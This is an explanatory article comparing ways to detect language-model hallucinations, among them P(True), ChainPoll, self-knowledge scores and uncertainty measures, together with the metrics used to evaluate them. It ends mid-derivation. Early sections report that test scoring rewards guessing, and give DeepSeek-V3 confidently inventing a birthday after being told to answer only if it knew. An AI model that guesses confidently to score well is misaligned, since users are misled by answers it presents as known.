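# Detecting hallucinations by asking the model: ChainPoll, P(True) and uncertainty measures compared

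## What are these methods for, and how is their success measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes contains hallucinations, which are statements that are false or unsupported by the text or knowledge they should be based on. Several methods look for hallucinations without using an outside source. Some ask the model whether its answer is true or whether it knows the subject. Others measure how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated. Developers of new detectors usually compare them with these methods as baselines.

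Hallucinations come in two kinds. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A closed-domain hallucination is a claim that the text supplied in the prompt does not support. In an example from *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023), taken from a set of questions about Covid-19, a search system had placed four passages in the prompt. The model's response described a study of severe influenza cases in hospital over five seasons, from 2010 to 2015, but none of the passages directly supported that description.

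Some papers call open-domain and closed-domain hallucinations extrinsic and intrinsic, with slightly different definitions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as a claim that is inconsistent with the model's training data, whether or not the claim is true. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination by this definition. Friel and Sanyal's definition counts it as one because it is false. A true answer can also be a hallucination in closed-domain cases. For example, if a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because the document doesn't support it.

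Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They would not count "I don't know" as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of existing detectors, counts a refusal to answer as one. A detector that only flags refusals would therefore get credit in that evaluation for flags that Kim and colleagues would consider false alarms.

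### Detection without an answer key

When correct answers are available, finding a model's errors is mostly a matter of comparison. They aren't available in live use because, as Friel and Sanyal point out, users can send a deployed system anything, and nobody can write the right response to every possible message in advance. A developer who wants to try a model on a new task right away has the same problem.

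Users also cannot rely on a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know". A model that guesses with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than it would get for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise their models for such tests reward guessing, which helps hallucinations persist through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant.

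A detector that needs no reference answer scores each response as it appears, and the operator can use the score to decide what to do next. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list the options: withhold the answer, check it against an outside source, send the question to a stronger model or pass it to a human expert. Researchers need reference answers only to test the detector. They run it on questions whose answers they know, without showing it those answers, and then measure how well its scores match the errors.

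### Four families and what they need to see

The methods fall into four families. In P(True), the model judges whether a proposed answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". In ChainPoll, a judge model checks an answer for hallucinations several times, reasoning in writing each time, and the score is the share of "yes" votes. Self-knowledge methods use the model's own estimate of what it knows. This can be a confidence stated in words or numbers, or P(IK) (for "I know"), the model's predicted probability of answering a question correctly, made without seeing a particular answer. Uncertainty measures are calculated from token probabilities or from the variation among repeated answers, without asking the model for a judgement. Semantic entropy, for instance, groups answers that mean the same and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.

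A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the input $x$ and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which is at most one, so long answers tend to have low probabilities whether or not they are right.

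White-box methods need these token probabilities or the model's internal states, while black-box methods need only the generated text. Many commercial models reach their users through restricted interfaces that expose neither probabilities nor internal states, and Wang and Zhang note that a black-box method is often the only feasible one in those cases. P(True) in its original form is white-box, and ChainPoll is black-box. The distinction is not always clear in practice. When Friel and Sanyal worked with OpenAI's interface in 2023, it returned some of the probabilities, which they used to calculate an approximate entropy.

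Methods that compare repeated answers also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises every token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one token has a probability of 60% and its only rival 40%, the model picks the more likely token 60% of the time at temperature 1.0 and about 98% of the time at 0.1. *The Illusion of Progress* samples ten answers per question at 1.0 to measure variation and one "best answer" at 0.1, which a judge marks right or wrong. Such a set-up tests an uncertainty score that describes the question against a mark given to one particular answer.

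### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the answers that receive a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right. Formally, for every value $q$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

Discrimination is how well the score ranks wrong answers apart from right ones, whatever its numerical values.

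The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right one. For a set $W$ of wrong answers and a set $R$ of right ones, with error scores $s$ (one minus the confidence will do), one compares every possible pair and counts a tie as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|R|}\sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in R}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

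Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, the wrong answer has the higher score in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (Wang and Zhang use ten), takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ that it holds out of $N$:

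$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer at 0.95 confidence adds about 0.90 to the sum, while one at 0.5 adds 0.25.

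Two hypothetical models, each right 70% of the time, illustrate the difference between calibration and discrimination. The first reports a confidence of 0.70 for every answer. The second reports 0.99 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one.

| | Always 0.70 | 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.278 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.271 |

The constant model has no calibration error, because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and 70% of them are right. It is useless as a detector, though, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. The other model is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.978 and an accuracy of 0.70, yet a cut-off at 0.97 would catch all its errors with no false alarms. The Brier score, which combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, is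 better for the constant model.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. With a modest number of labelled answers, an engineer can learn that a score of 0.95 means "wrong" here and relabel the scale. Relabelling can't help the constant model, because its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong. But a user who has no such labels and takes the scores at face value is better off with the calibrated model, because they may trust a wrong answer marked 95% certain. Friel and Sanyal don't claim that their scores are calibrated, and treat them as ordered values rather than probabilities.

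AUROC does not change with the share of wrong answers in the data, even though an alarm is less useful when wrong answers are rare. For example, a detector might catch 80% of wrong answers and also flag 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 450 alarms, of which 400 are justified. If only 50 are wrong, it raises 135 alarms, of which 40 are justified. For this reason, many papers also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is the share of alarms that are justified and recall is the share of errors caught. An uninformative score has an AUPRC equal to the share of errors in the data, so an AUPRC means little unless the paper also gives that share.

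### The value of throwing answers away

The prediction–rejection ratio, or PRR, comes closer to what an operator does with a score. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a software toolkit for uncertainty measures, credits it to Malinin and colleagues (2017). The calculation, as *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) sets it out, begins by sorting the answers by uncertainty. One rejects the most uncertain share of them, records the average quality of the rest, and repeats this for larger and larger shares. The area $A$ under the resulting curve then goes on a scale between random rejection and an oracle that always rejects the worst answers first:

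$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance, meaning that the score tends to reject the better answers.

Suppose there are four answers, three right and one wrong, and the wrong one is the second most uncertain. If answers are rejected from most to least uncertain, the average quality of those left is 0.75 after no rejections, 0.67 after one, and 1 after two or three. The oracle rejects the wrong answer first and gets 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, while random rejection stays at 0.75 on average. Summed over the four steps, the score gains 0.42 over random and the oracle gains 0.75, so the PRR is 0.42 / 0.75 = 0.56.

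*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses PRR rather than AUROC as its main measure because the normalisation makes it robust to an imbalance between right and wrong answers. PRR also accepts graded quality, which suits summaries and translations that can't be marked simply right or wrong. Papers compute PRR over different parts of the curve, so each paper's method needs checking. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use the whole curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50%, on the grounds that hardly anyone would discard more than half of a system's answers. In the four-answer example, stopping at 50% lowers the PRR from 0.56 to 0.33, even though the scores are the same.

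### Why weak baselines flatter new methods

None of these figures means much alone. An AUROC of 0.75 is better than guessing, but a new detector looks impressive if its developers compare it only with chance or with a careless version of an older method. A fairer test is whether it beats the best low-compute alternative, which can require almost no compute.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined six benchmarks and found that four of them place the correct and the hallucinated answer together in the prompt. They then built a control score using only the similarity in wording between the two answers. Without any access to the model, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark. The score cannot be deployed because it needs the reference answer, but it shows that a detector can do well on HaluEval by picking up phrasing. On the two benchmarks where models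 had answered freely, the control score fell to about 0.5, and most of the established detectors were also near chance. The exceptions were classifiers that Hussain and Kantarcioglu had trained on the model's internal states with labelled examples, and these did better on only one of the two benchmarks.

Answer length is another simple baseline. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple length statistics, such as the mean and spread across repeated answers, often match or beat more elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy. Agnimo and colleagues ran 46 uncertainty estimators on RAGTruth, a benchmark in which human annotators marked unsupported passages in models' responses. For responses from Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, the number of tokens was the strongest signal, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best of the 46 estimators and 0.63 for P(True). In this study, a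 response counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage, and a long response has more room for one. The hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth. Among responses of similar length, token count was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57.

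## How does P(True) get a probability from a true-or-false question?

A model's probability for a whole answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, because it depends on the answer's length and wording. For example, a model asked to name the first president of the United States may put nearly all its probability on correct answers but divide it between "Washington", "George Washington" and a dozen full sentences, so that no single answer looks likely. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic avoided both problems by having the model judge whether a finished answer is true or false. The judgement is a single letter, so length and wording don't distort its probability.

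### From two letters to a score

The researcher first prompts the model with the question and samples an answer at temperature 1.0. A second prompt repeats the question, gives the sampled answer after "Proposed Answer:", lists the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The next token should be A or B. The researcher needs only the probability that the model assigns to each letter, so the model doesn't have to write one.

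Some probability usually goes to other tokens, so one rescales the two values to sum to one. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, write out the formula, which in simplified notation is

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

If the model gives A (True) a probability of 0.72 and B (False) a probability of 0.18, P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The remaining 0.10, which the model spread over other tokens, is not counted.

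The rescaling can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to write either letter. Probabilities of 0.004 for A and 0.001 for B also give 0.80. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, deals with this by searching the model's response for a token that contains "true" or "false" and reading the probabilities there.

P(True) also depends on how spelling is handled. Many later versions of the method use the words "True" and "False" instead of letters, and a model may have separate tokens for "True", "true" and each of these with a space in front. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all the spellings, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses only the most likely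 spelling of each word. Two papers can therefore report different values of P(True) for the same model and the same answer. If "True" gets 0.40, "true" 0.20 and "False" 0.30, adding up the spellings gives 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67, while using only the most likely ones gives 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57.

### The experiments of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options of multiple-choice tests. But a model can do that by comparing the options with each other, without judging whether any is right. So before trying true-or-false questions, the team replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model was biased against the new option, and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help.

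Asking about one option at a time worked better. The team showed the model questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, each with either the correct option or a random wrong one. The largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

They then moved on to answers that the models had written themselves. The four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. All were base models, which learn only to predict text and have had no training as assistants. There were five tasks:

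- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- Lambada, in which the model supplies a word missing from a passage
- simple arithmetic
- GSM8k, school mathematics problems with written solutions
- HumanEval, in which the model writes short Python programs that must pass tests

In what the team called the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained six hand-written examples but none from the task itself. It was the first prompt they tried, and they did not optimise it. The 52-billion-parameter model's scores noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones but were poorly calibrated. Most were close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost every answer scored above 50%.

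Putting 20 examples from the same task into the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC, as one would expect if the examples mainly help the model set the scale of its probabilities. However, each example needs a known right answer, and the team drew the examples from the test set itself.

Another change was to show the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them. In the paper's example, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the model must judge whether the answer "James Monroe" is true. The list of "brainstormed ideas" contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. Unlike a single proposed answer, the list shows that the model's answers vary and that Jefferson is the most common.

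This improved results significantly on the short-answer tasks but less on GSM8k and HumanEval, probably because correct programs and written solutions seldom look alike, so differences among samples are weaker evidence of an error. When Kadavath and colleagues measured entropy on HumanEval, they also found that larger models often wrote diverse correct programs for the same problem. Combining the five samples with the 20 examples gave the best Brier score on every task.

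Kadavath and colleagues also tested P(True) as a filter, keeping only answers that scored above 0.5. These answers were right substantially more often than the models' answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. They concluded that verification improves faster than generation as models grow. This is less clear from the Brier scores on the hard tasks, because small models got nearly every HumanEval problem wrong and could earn a good score there by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

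### Why a model's own answers are hard to judge

Judging their own answers was harder for the models than judging the options in a test. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a sampled answer may lie close to the model's own boundary between valid and invalid answers, because the model would be unlikely to produce an obviously wrong one. The model may also be overconfident about its own samples, and wrong options written by someone else can be easier to reject. A language model also usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's.

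To test this, the team had models of each size judge answers from models of the other sizes. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify, whatever the size of the judge. Larger models were better judges, including of their own answers.

A model may also agree too readily with whatever it is shown. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) calls this suggestibility bias: models tend to affirm any answer put to them, which raises P(True) for right and wrong answers alike. The remedy in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* is to ask the same question about some alternative answers, or distractors, and compare. For an answer $a$ and distractors $d_1, \dots, d_K$,

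$$\mathrm{NormP}(a) = \frac{e^{P(a)/\tau}}{e^{P(a)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{P(d_k)/\tau}}$$

where $P$ is the ordinary P(True) and $\tau$ is a constant chosen for each model. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.1 and the answer scores 0.95. If two distractors score 0.90 and 0.85, the new score is only 0.51, because the model would have accepted almost anything. If they score 0.20 and 0.10, it is above 0.99. Multiple-choice tests supply distractors ready-made, but for an open question someone has to produce them.

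### Judging, choosing and rejecting candidates

A developer who samples several answers can also use self-evaluation to pick the best one. Ren, Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023). They sampled four answers per question, mainly from Google's PaLM-2 Large, and removed duplicates.

Sample and Eval, a version of P(True), scores each candidate answer separately. The prompt asks whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", and the score is the rescaled probability of "Yes". The candidate with the highest score becomes the answer. A variant also shows the model the other candidates, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

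In Sample and Select, the model sees four candidate answers as lettered options and chooses one. The probability of the chosen letter is a doubtful measure of confidence. If two candidates are right, they split the probability, so the score drops even when the model chooses a right answer. If all four are wrong, the model still has to choose one. Ren and colleagues therefore added "none of the above" as an extra option. The system never returns it as an answer, but the more probability it receives, the lower the confidence in the chosen candidate.

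The Hybrid method chooses a candidate with Sample and Select, then scores it with the separate yes-or-no question. It can also subtract the probability of "none of the above" from that score. If the chosen answer gets 0.90 for "Yes" and "none of the above" gets 0.15, the final score is 0.75.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues' main measure, which they call "Calibration-AUC", is the AUROC of the confidence score, so it measures discrimination rather than calibration.

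| AUROC on TruthfulQA | PaLM-2 Large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.398 | 0.405 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 0.501 | 0.421 |
| Sample and Select | 0.532 | 0.480 |
| Sample and Select with "none of the above" | 0.726 | not available |
| Sample and Eval | 0.738 | 0.485 |
| Sample and Eval, other candidates shown | 0.688 | 0.514 |
| Hybrid | 0.738 | 0.517 |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 0.753 | not available |

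Self-evaluation turned a useless score into a fairly good one for PaLM-2, but for GPT-3 it raised the AUROC to little more than chance. PaLM-2 also showed no gain when summarising Reddit posts, where Sample and Eval reached 0.523, against 0.532 for the length-adjusted probability. The quality labels in that test came from another model that matched human ratings only 71% of the time, which limited how well even a good score could do.

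The "none of the above" option raised Sample and Select's score from 0.532 to 0.726 here, although it had failed in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues needed the model to choose it whenever it was correct. For a ranking, the option's probability only has to be higher on questions where the candidates are bad, even if the model hardly ever chooses it.

Showing PaLM-2 the other candidates lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA, whereas it had helped on short answers in 2022. Removing duplicate candidates may be part of the reason. In the third-president example, the useful clue was that Jefferson appeared twice, which a list without duplicates would not show.

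The GPT-3 column has gaps because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It returned none for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Ren and colleagues could not test those models. Sampling the verdict repeatedly, as ChainPoll does, avoids the need for token probabilities.

### Does a larger model judge itself better?

In September 2026, Kapikiran and colleagues ran the same set of methods on five newer models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3-3B to GPT-4.1. Besides TruthfulQA, they used MMLU, which covers academic subjects from mathematics to law, and MedMCQA, which has questions from medical entrance exams. For P(True), each model gave one answer per question and then judged it, using the yes-or-no prompt of Ren and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five models tested, marked the answers right or wrong by comparing them with the reference answers.

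| AUROC of single-answer P(True), with accuracy in brackets | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (65%) | 0.62 (56%) | 0.64 (42%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 (60%) | 0.51 (60%) | 0.50 (40%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 (61%) | 0.66 (48%) | 0.67 (31%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.71 (48%) | 0.67 (38%) | 0.67 (19%) |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.57 (36%) | 0.67 (35%) | 0.65 (20%) |

GPT-4.1 was far more accurate than the 3-billion model on every test, but its P(True) ranked answers better only on TruthfulQA. On MMLU its AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the small model. GPT-OSS-120B's P(True) was at chance on every test, and Kapikiran and colleagues do not explain why. When they asked it the same yes-or-no question about its sampled candidates on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.65. The single-answer results may therefore reflect something about that run, so they are weak evidence that the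 model cannot judge answers.

None of the variants was clearly best either. Adding "none of the above" raised the AUROC in 26 of the 30 comparisons across the five models. But for GPT-4.1, plain P(True) had the highest AUROC of all nine scores on both TruthfulQA and MMLU. That comparison is a little unfair to the variants that choose among candidates, because they have already used self-evaluation once to pick an answer. This step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 65% to between 72% and 74%, and the wrong answers that remained were ones the model had already rated highly.

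Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation is about equally reliable across model sizes. They base this on the best of the nine scores for each model and test, which ranges from 0.62 to 0.74. Choosing the best of nine after seeing the results tends to reduce the differences between models. Also, two of the nine scores are plain answer probabilities that involve no self-evaluation, and one of these was the best score for GPT-OSS-120B on all three tests.

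The conclusion does not necessarily contradict the 2022 finding that self-evaluation improves with size, because the two studies measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues compared models from one family that had the same design and differed mainly in size. They used base models, put examples in the prompt, and measured calibration and the accuracy of the answers they kept, as well as AUROC. Kapikiran and colleagues compared post-trained models from several developers, gave them no examples of judgements, and measured only AUROC and accuracy. Differences in training could hide an effect of size in their results.

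The 2022 tests across model sizes showed that larger models are better judges but also write answers that are harder to judge. Self-evaluation therefore improves with size only if the first effect is stronger, which could differ between model families and tasks.

Phalod's results are consistent with this. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.77 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.89 for one with 7 billion. The AUROC was only 0.46 for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, which answered just 28% of the questions correctly and so may have known too little to judge its answers. On TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.67 for the larger Qwen model, compared with 0.74 for the total probability of the chosen option, which needs no second prompt. The smaller Qwen model's AUROC for P(True) rose from 0.55 to 0.62 when Phalod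 reworded the judging prompt as an audit.

The task can matter more than the size of the model. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) across three models answering questions about tables. For one of them, Gemini, the AUROC was 0.51 with P(True) and 0.81 with directly stated confidence.

Yeom and colleagues had better results with ten post-trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, tested in six languages. The average AUROC was 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on a multilingual version of MMLU. Calibration was poor, with an expected calibration error of 0.27 to 0.37 depending on the test. Changing only the language of the judging instruction shifted the calibration error by up to 0.04. In an extreme case, a correct answer in French had a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and less than 0.001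 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

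## How does ChainPoll turn repeated judgements into a score?

P(True) takes a model's judgement from a single token, so the model can't write out any reasoning first. This is a handicap when checking an answer takes several steps, such as finding two numbers in a passage and subtracting one from the other. ChainPoll, which Friel and Sanyal introduced in October 2023, has the judge model write out its reasoning before it gives a judgement.

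### From verdicts to a score

To score a response, the software asks the judge model whether the response contains any hallucinations. The judge reasons in writing and then answers yes or no. The software sends the same request several times, typically five, and the score is the share of "yes" verdicts. For $n$ judgements with verdicts $v_1, \dots, v_n$,

$$\text{ChainPoll} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_i = \text{yes}]$$

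Three "yes" verdicts out of five give a score of 0.6.

Friel and Sanyal, of the software company Galileo, used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo as the judge. The same model had written most of the responses in their tests, so these were mostly tests of self-evaluation. GPT-4 also detected hallucinations very well, but Friel and Sanyal considered it too expensive for routine use. Several judgements from gpt-3.5-turbo cost much less than one from GPT-4.

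Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason before it answers. Friel and Sanyal wrote a more elaborate prompt of this kind, called "detailed CoT", to get a specific and systematic explanation from the judge every time. The paper does not include the prompt, so anyone who reimplements ChainPoll from it has to write their own.

For the response about severe influenza cases, the judge restated the claim, then went through the four passages. It noted that the first did not describe such a study, the second was irrelevant, and the other two were about social networks and the spread of respiratory disease. It concluded that the documents did not support the response. An operator can show users this reasoning to explain why the response was flagged. Friel and Sanyal acknowledge research suggesting that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but they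 argue that a correct argument is useful to the reader either way.

ChainPoll has two versions, which differ only in the prompt. ChainPoll-Correctness checks for open-domain hallucinations, and ChainPoll-Adherence checks for closed-domain ones. In the example of the 2024 Games on Mars, the response "Paris" should fail Adherence but could pass Correctness.

In both versions, the judge reads the whole response and gives one verdict on it. A score of 0.2 means one judgement in five found a hallucination, not that a fifth of the response is wrong. In its product documentation, Galileo argues that judging the whole response catches errors that a tool misses when it splits the response into separate statements. Its example is a question about the risk factors found in "the second case-controlled study". The response listed three factors that the documents mention, but not as findings of that study.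 ChainPoll rejected the response, while RAGAS, a rival tool that checks statements one at a time, gave it a perfect score because each statement was arguably true by itself. Galileo picked this example to promote its own product, so it shows that splitting can miss errors but not how often it does.

The product's scale is the reverse of the paper's. In its Adherence prompt, "yes" means that the documents support the response, so a higher score is better. Two "yes" verdicts out of three give 0.667 in the product, which corresponds to 0.333 in the paper.

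### What ChainPoll changed in G-Eval

Repeated judging predates ChainPoll. Friel and Sanyal name G-Eval, also from 2023, as the closest earlier method. As they describe it, G-Eval asks a model to rate a response from 1 to 5 and weights each rating by its token probability. If "4" has probability 0.6 and "5" has 0.4, the score is 4.4. When the probabilities are unavailable, G-Eval samples 20 ratings and averages them.

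ChainPoll asks for a yes-or-no verdict instead of a rating. It also asks for the reasoning before the verdict, whereas G-Eval's prompts asked for no reasoning or asked for it after the rating, when it could no longer affect the result. Friel and Sanyal report that yes-or-no verdicts worked better than numerical scores in early experiments, even with a single judgement, but they give no figures. Galileo says this is because a numerical scale is ambiguous unless the prompt defines every step. A judge rating a response from 0 to 10 has no clear basis for choosing 8 over 7, and Galileo saw such ratings vary widely when it ran the same input again.

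### The RealHall results

Friel and Sanyal tested ChainPoll on RealHall, a collection of four datasets that they assembled because they found most older ones too easy or too unlike real use. Two are for closed-domain hallucinations:

- COVID-QA with retrieval is the source of the influenza example. The search system picks the passages for each question from a collection of 250,000.
- DROP contains questions that require reasoning over several facts in a passage, such as subtracting one number from another.

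The other two are for open-domain hallucinations:

- Open Assistant prompts are opening messages that people wrote for a chatbot, on many subjects.
- TriviaQA is the trivia set that Kadavath and colleagues also used. The model answers its questions without any documents.

Friel and Sanyal compared ChainPoll with several other detectors. SelfCheck-BertScore and SelfCheck-NGram compare a response with about 20 new responses to the same prompt. TRUE is a model trained to check whether one text supports another, so it applies only to the closed-domain datasets. GPTScore and pseudo-entropy use token probabilities. The table gives AUROCs. The average for ChainPoll with an ordinary reasoning prompt was calculated from the four figures in its row.

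| | Open Assistant | TriviaQA | COVID-QA | DROP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.785 | 0.794 | 0.781 |
| ChainPoll, ordinary reasoning prompt | 0.629 | 0.818 | 0.707 | 0.537 | 0.673 |
| SelfCheck-BertScore | 0.555 | 0.784 | 0.686 | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| SelfCheck-NGram | 0.516 | 0.757 | 0.581 | 0.722 | 0.644 |
| G-Eval | 0.533 | 0.615 | 0.650 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Pseudo-entropy | 0.520 | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.550 |
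| GPTScore | 0.487 | 0.492 | 0.622 | 0.494 | 0.524 |
| TRUE | – | – | 0.727 | 0.459 | – |

ChainPoll had the highest AUROC on every dataset, averaging 0.781 compared with 0.673 for SelfCheck-BertScore. It also needed about a quarter as many extra model responses.

However, ChainPoll's lead depends on the detailed prompt. With an ordinary reasoning prompt and the same voting, its average AUROC falls to 0.673, level with SelfCheck-BertScore. More than half of that decline comes from the DROP dataset, where AUROC falls from 0.794 to 0.537, barely above chance. On the other three datasets, ChainPoll with the ordinary prompt still beats SelfCheck-BertScore by 0.02 to 0.07, although the tables give no margins of error.

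The contribution of voting is unknown, because the paper does not compare five votes with one or any other number. G-Eval's result suggests that averaging many judgements is not enough alone. The paper's cost estimates put G-Eval at 20 judgements per response, four times as many as ChainPoll, yet its average AUROC was only 0.579. But G-Eval also used a different prompt and scale, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of voting.

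The paper also doesn't include P(True) as a baseline. The original version of P(True) needs token probabilities, which weren't available for gpt-3.5-turbo. Friel and Sanyal could instead have sampled true-or-false verdicts without reasoning, which would have shown how much the reasoning adds.

The missing probabilities also weakened the entropy baseline. Friel and Sanyal calculated it with text-curie-001, an older model, so it measured that model's uncertainty about text it had not written. They got similar results with two other models, but neither was gpt-3.5-turbo. The average of 0.550 is therefore poor evidence of how well a model's own token probabilities can detect hallucinations.

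The labels are another weakness. Friel and Sanyal started with human labels for the Open Assistant responses and found that GPT-4's labels differed from the annotators' no more often than the annotators' labels differed from each other. They then used GPT-4 alone to label COVID-QA and TriviaQA, so AUROC on those two datasets measures how well a detector predicts GPT-4's labels. ChainPoll uses another OpenAI model with similar instructions, which might share some of GPT-4's mistakes. That would favour ChainPoll over methods that compare wording.

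DROP is less exposed to this problem. Its labels come from a rule that counts a response as hallucinated only if it shares no words with the reference answer. GPT-4 still had some influence on the labels, because Friel and Sanyal chose the word-overlap cut-off that agreed best with its judgements.

Galileo sells a product built on ChainPoll, so its researchers had a commercial interest in the result. They also worked hard on their own prompt but only lightly adapted the G-Eval and GPTScore prompts to the new tasks. The figures may be right, but they need independent confirmation.

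In an appendix, the paper also compares methods on SummEval, an older set of news summaries with human ratings, where the results were less one-sided. ChainPoll's Spearman rank correlation with the ratings was 0.427, below the 0.458 for perplexity, a simple score based on token probabilities. Its Kendall rank correlation was slightly higher than perplexity's, at 0.383 against 0.364. Friel and Sanyal attribute perplexity's success to the weak models that wrote many of the summaries, some of which were nearly incoherent and therefore easy to spot.

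### What the share of votes estimates

Like P(True), ChainPoll estimates a probability. Let $x$ be the prompt and response under judgement, and let $z$ be one possible piece of written reasoning. The judge writes $z$ with probability $p(z \mid x)$ and then answers "yes" with probability $p(\text{yes} \mid x, z)$. The chance that a single run ends in "yes" is the average over all the reasoning that the judge might write:

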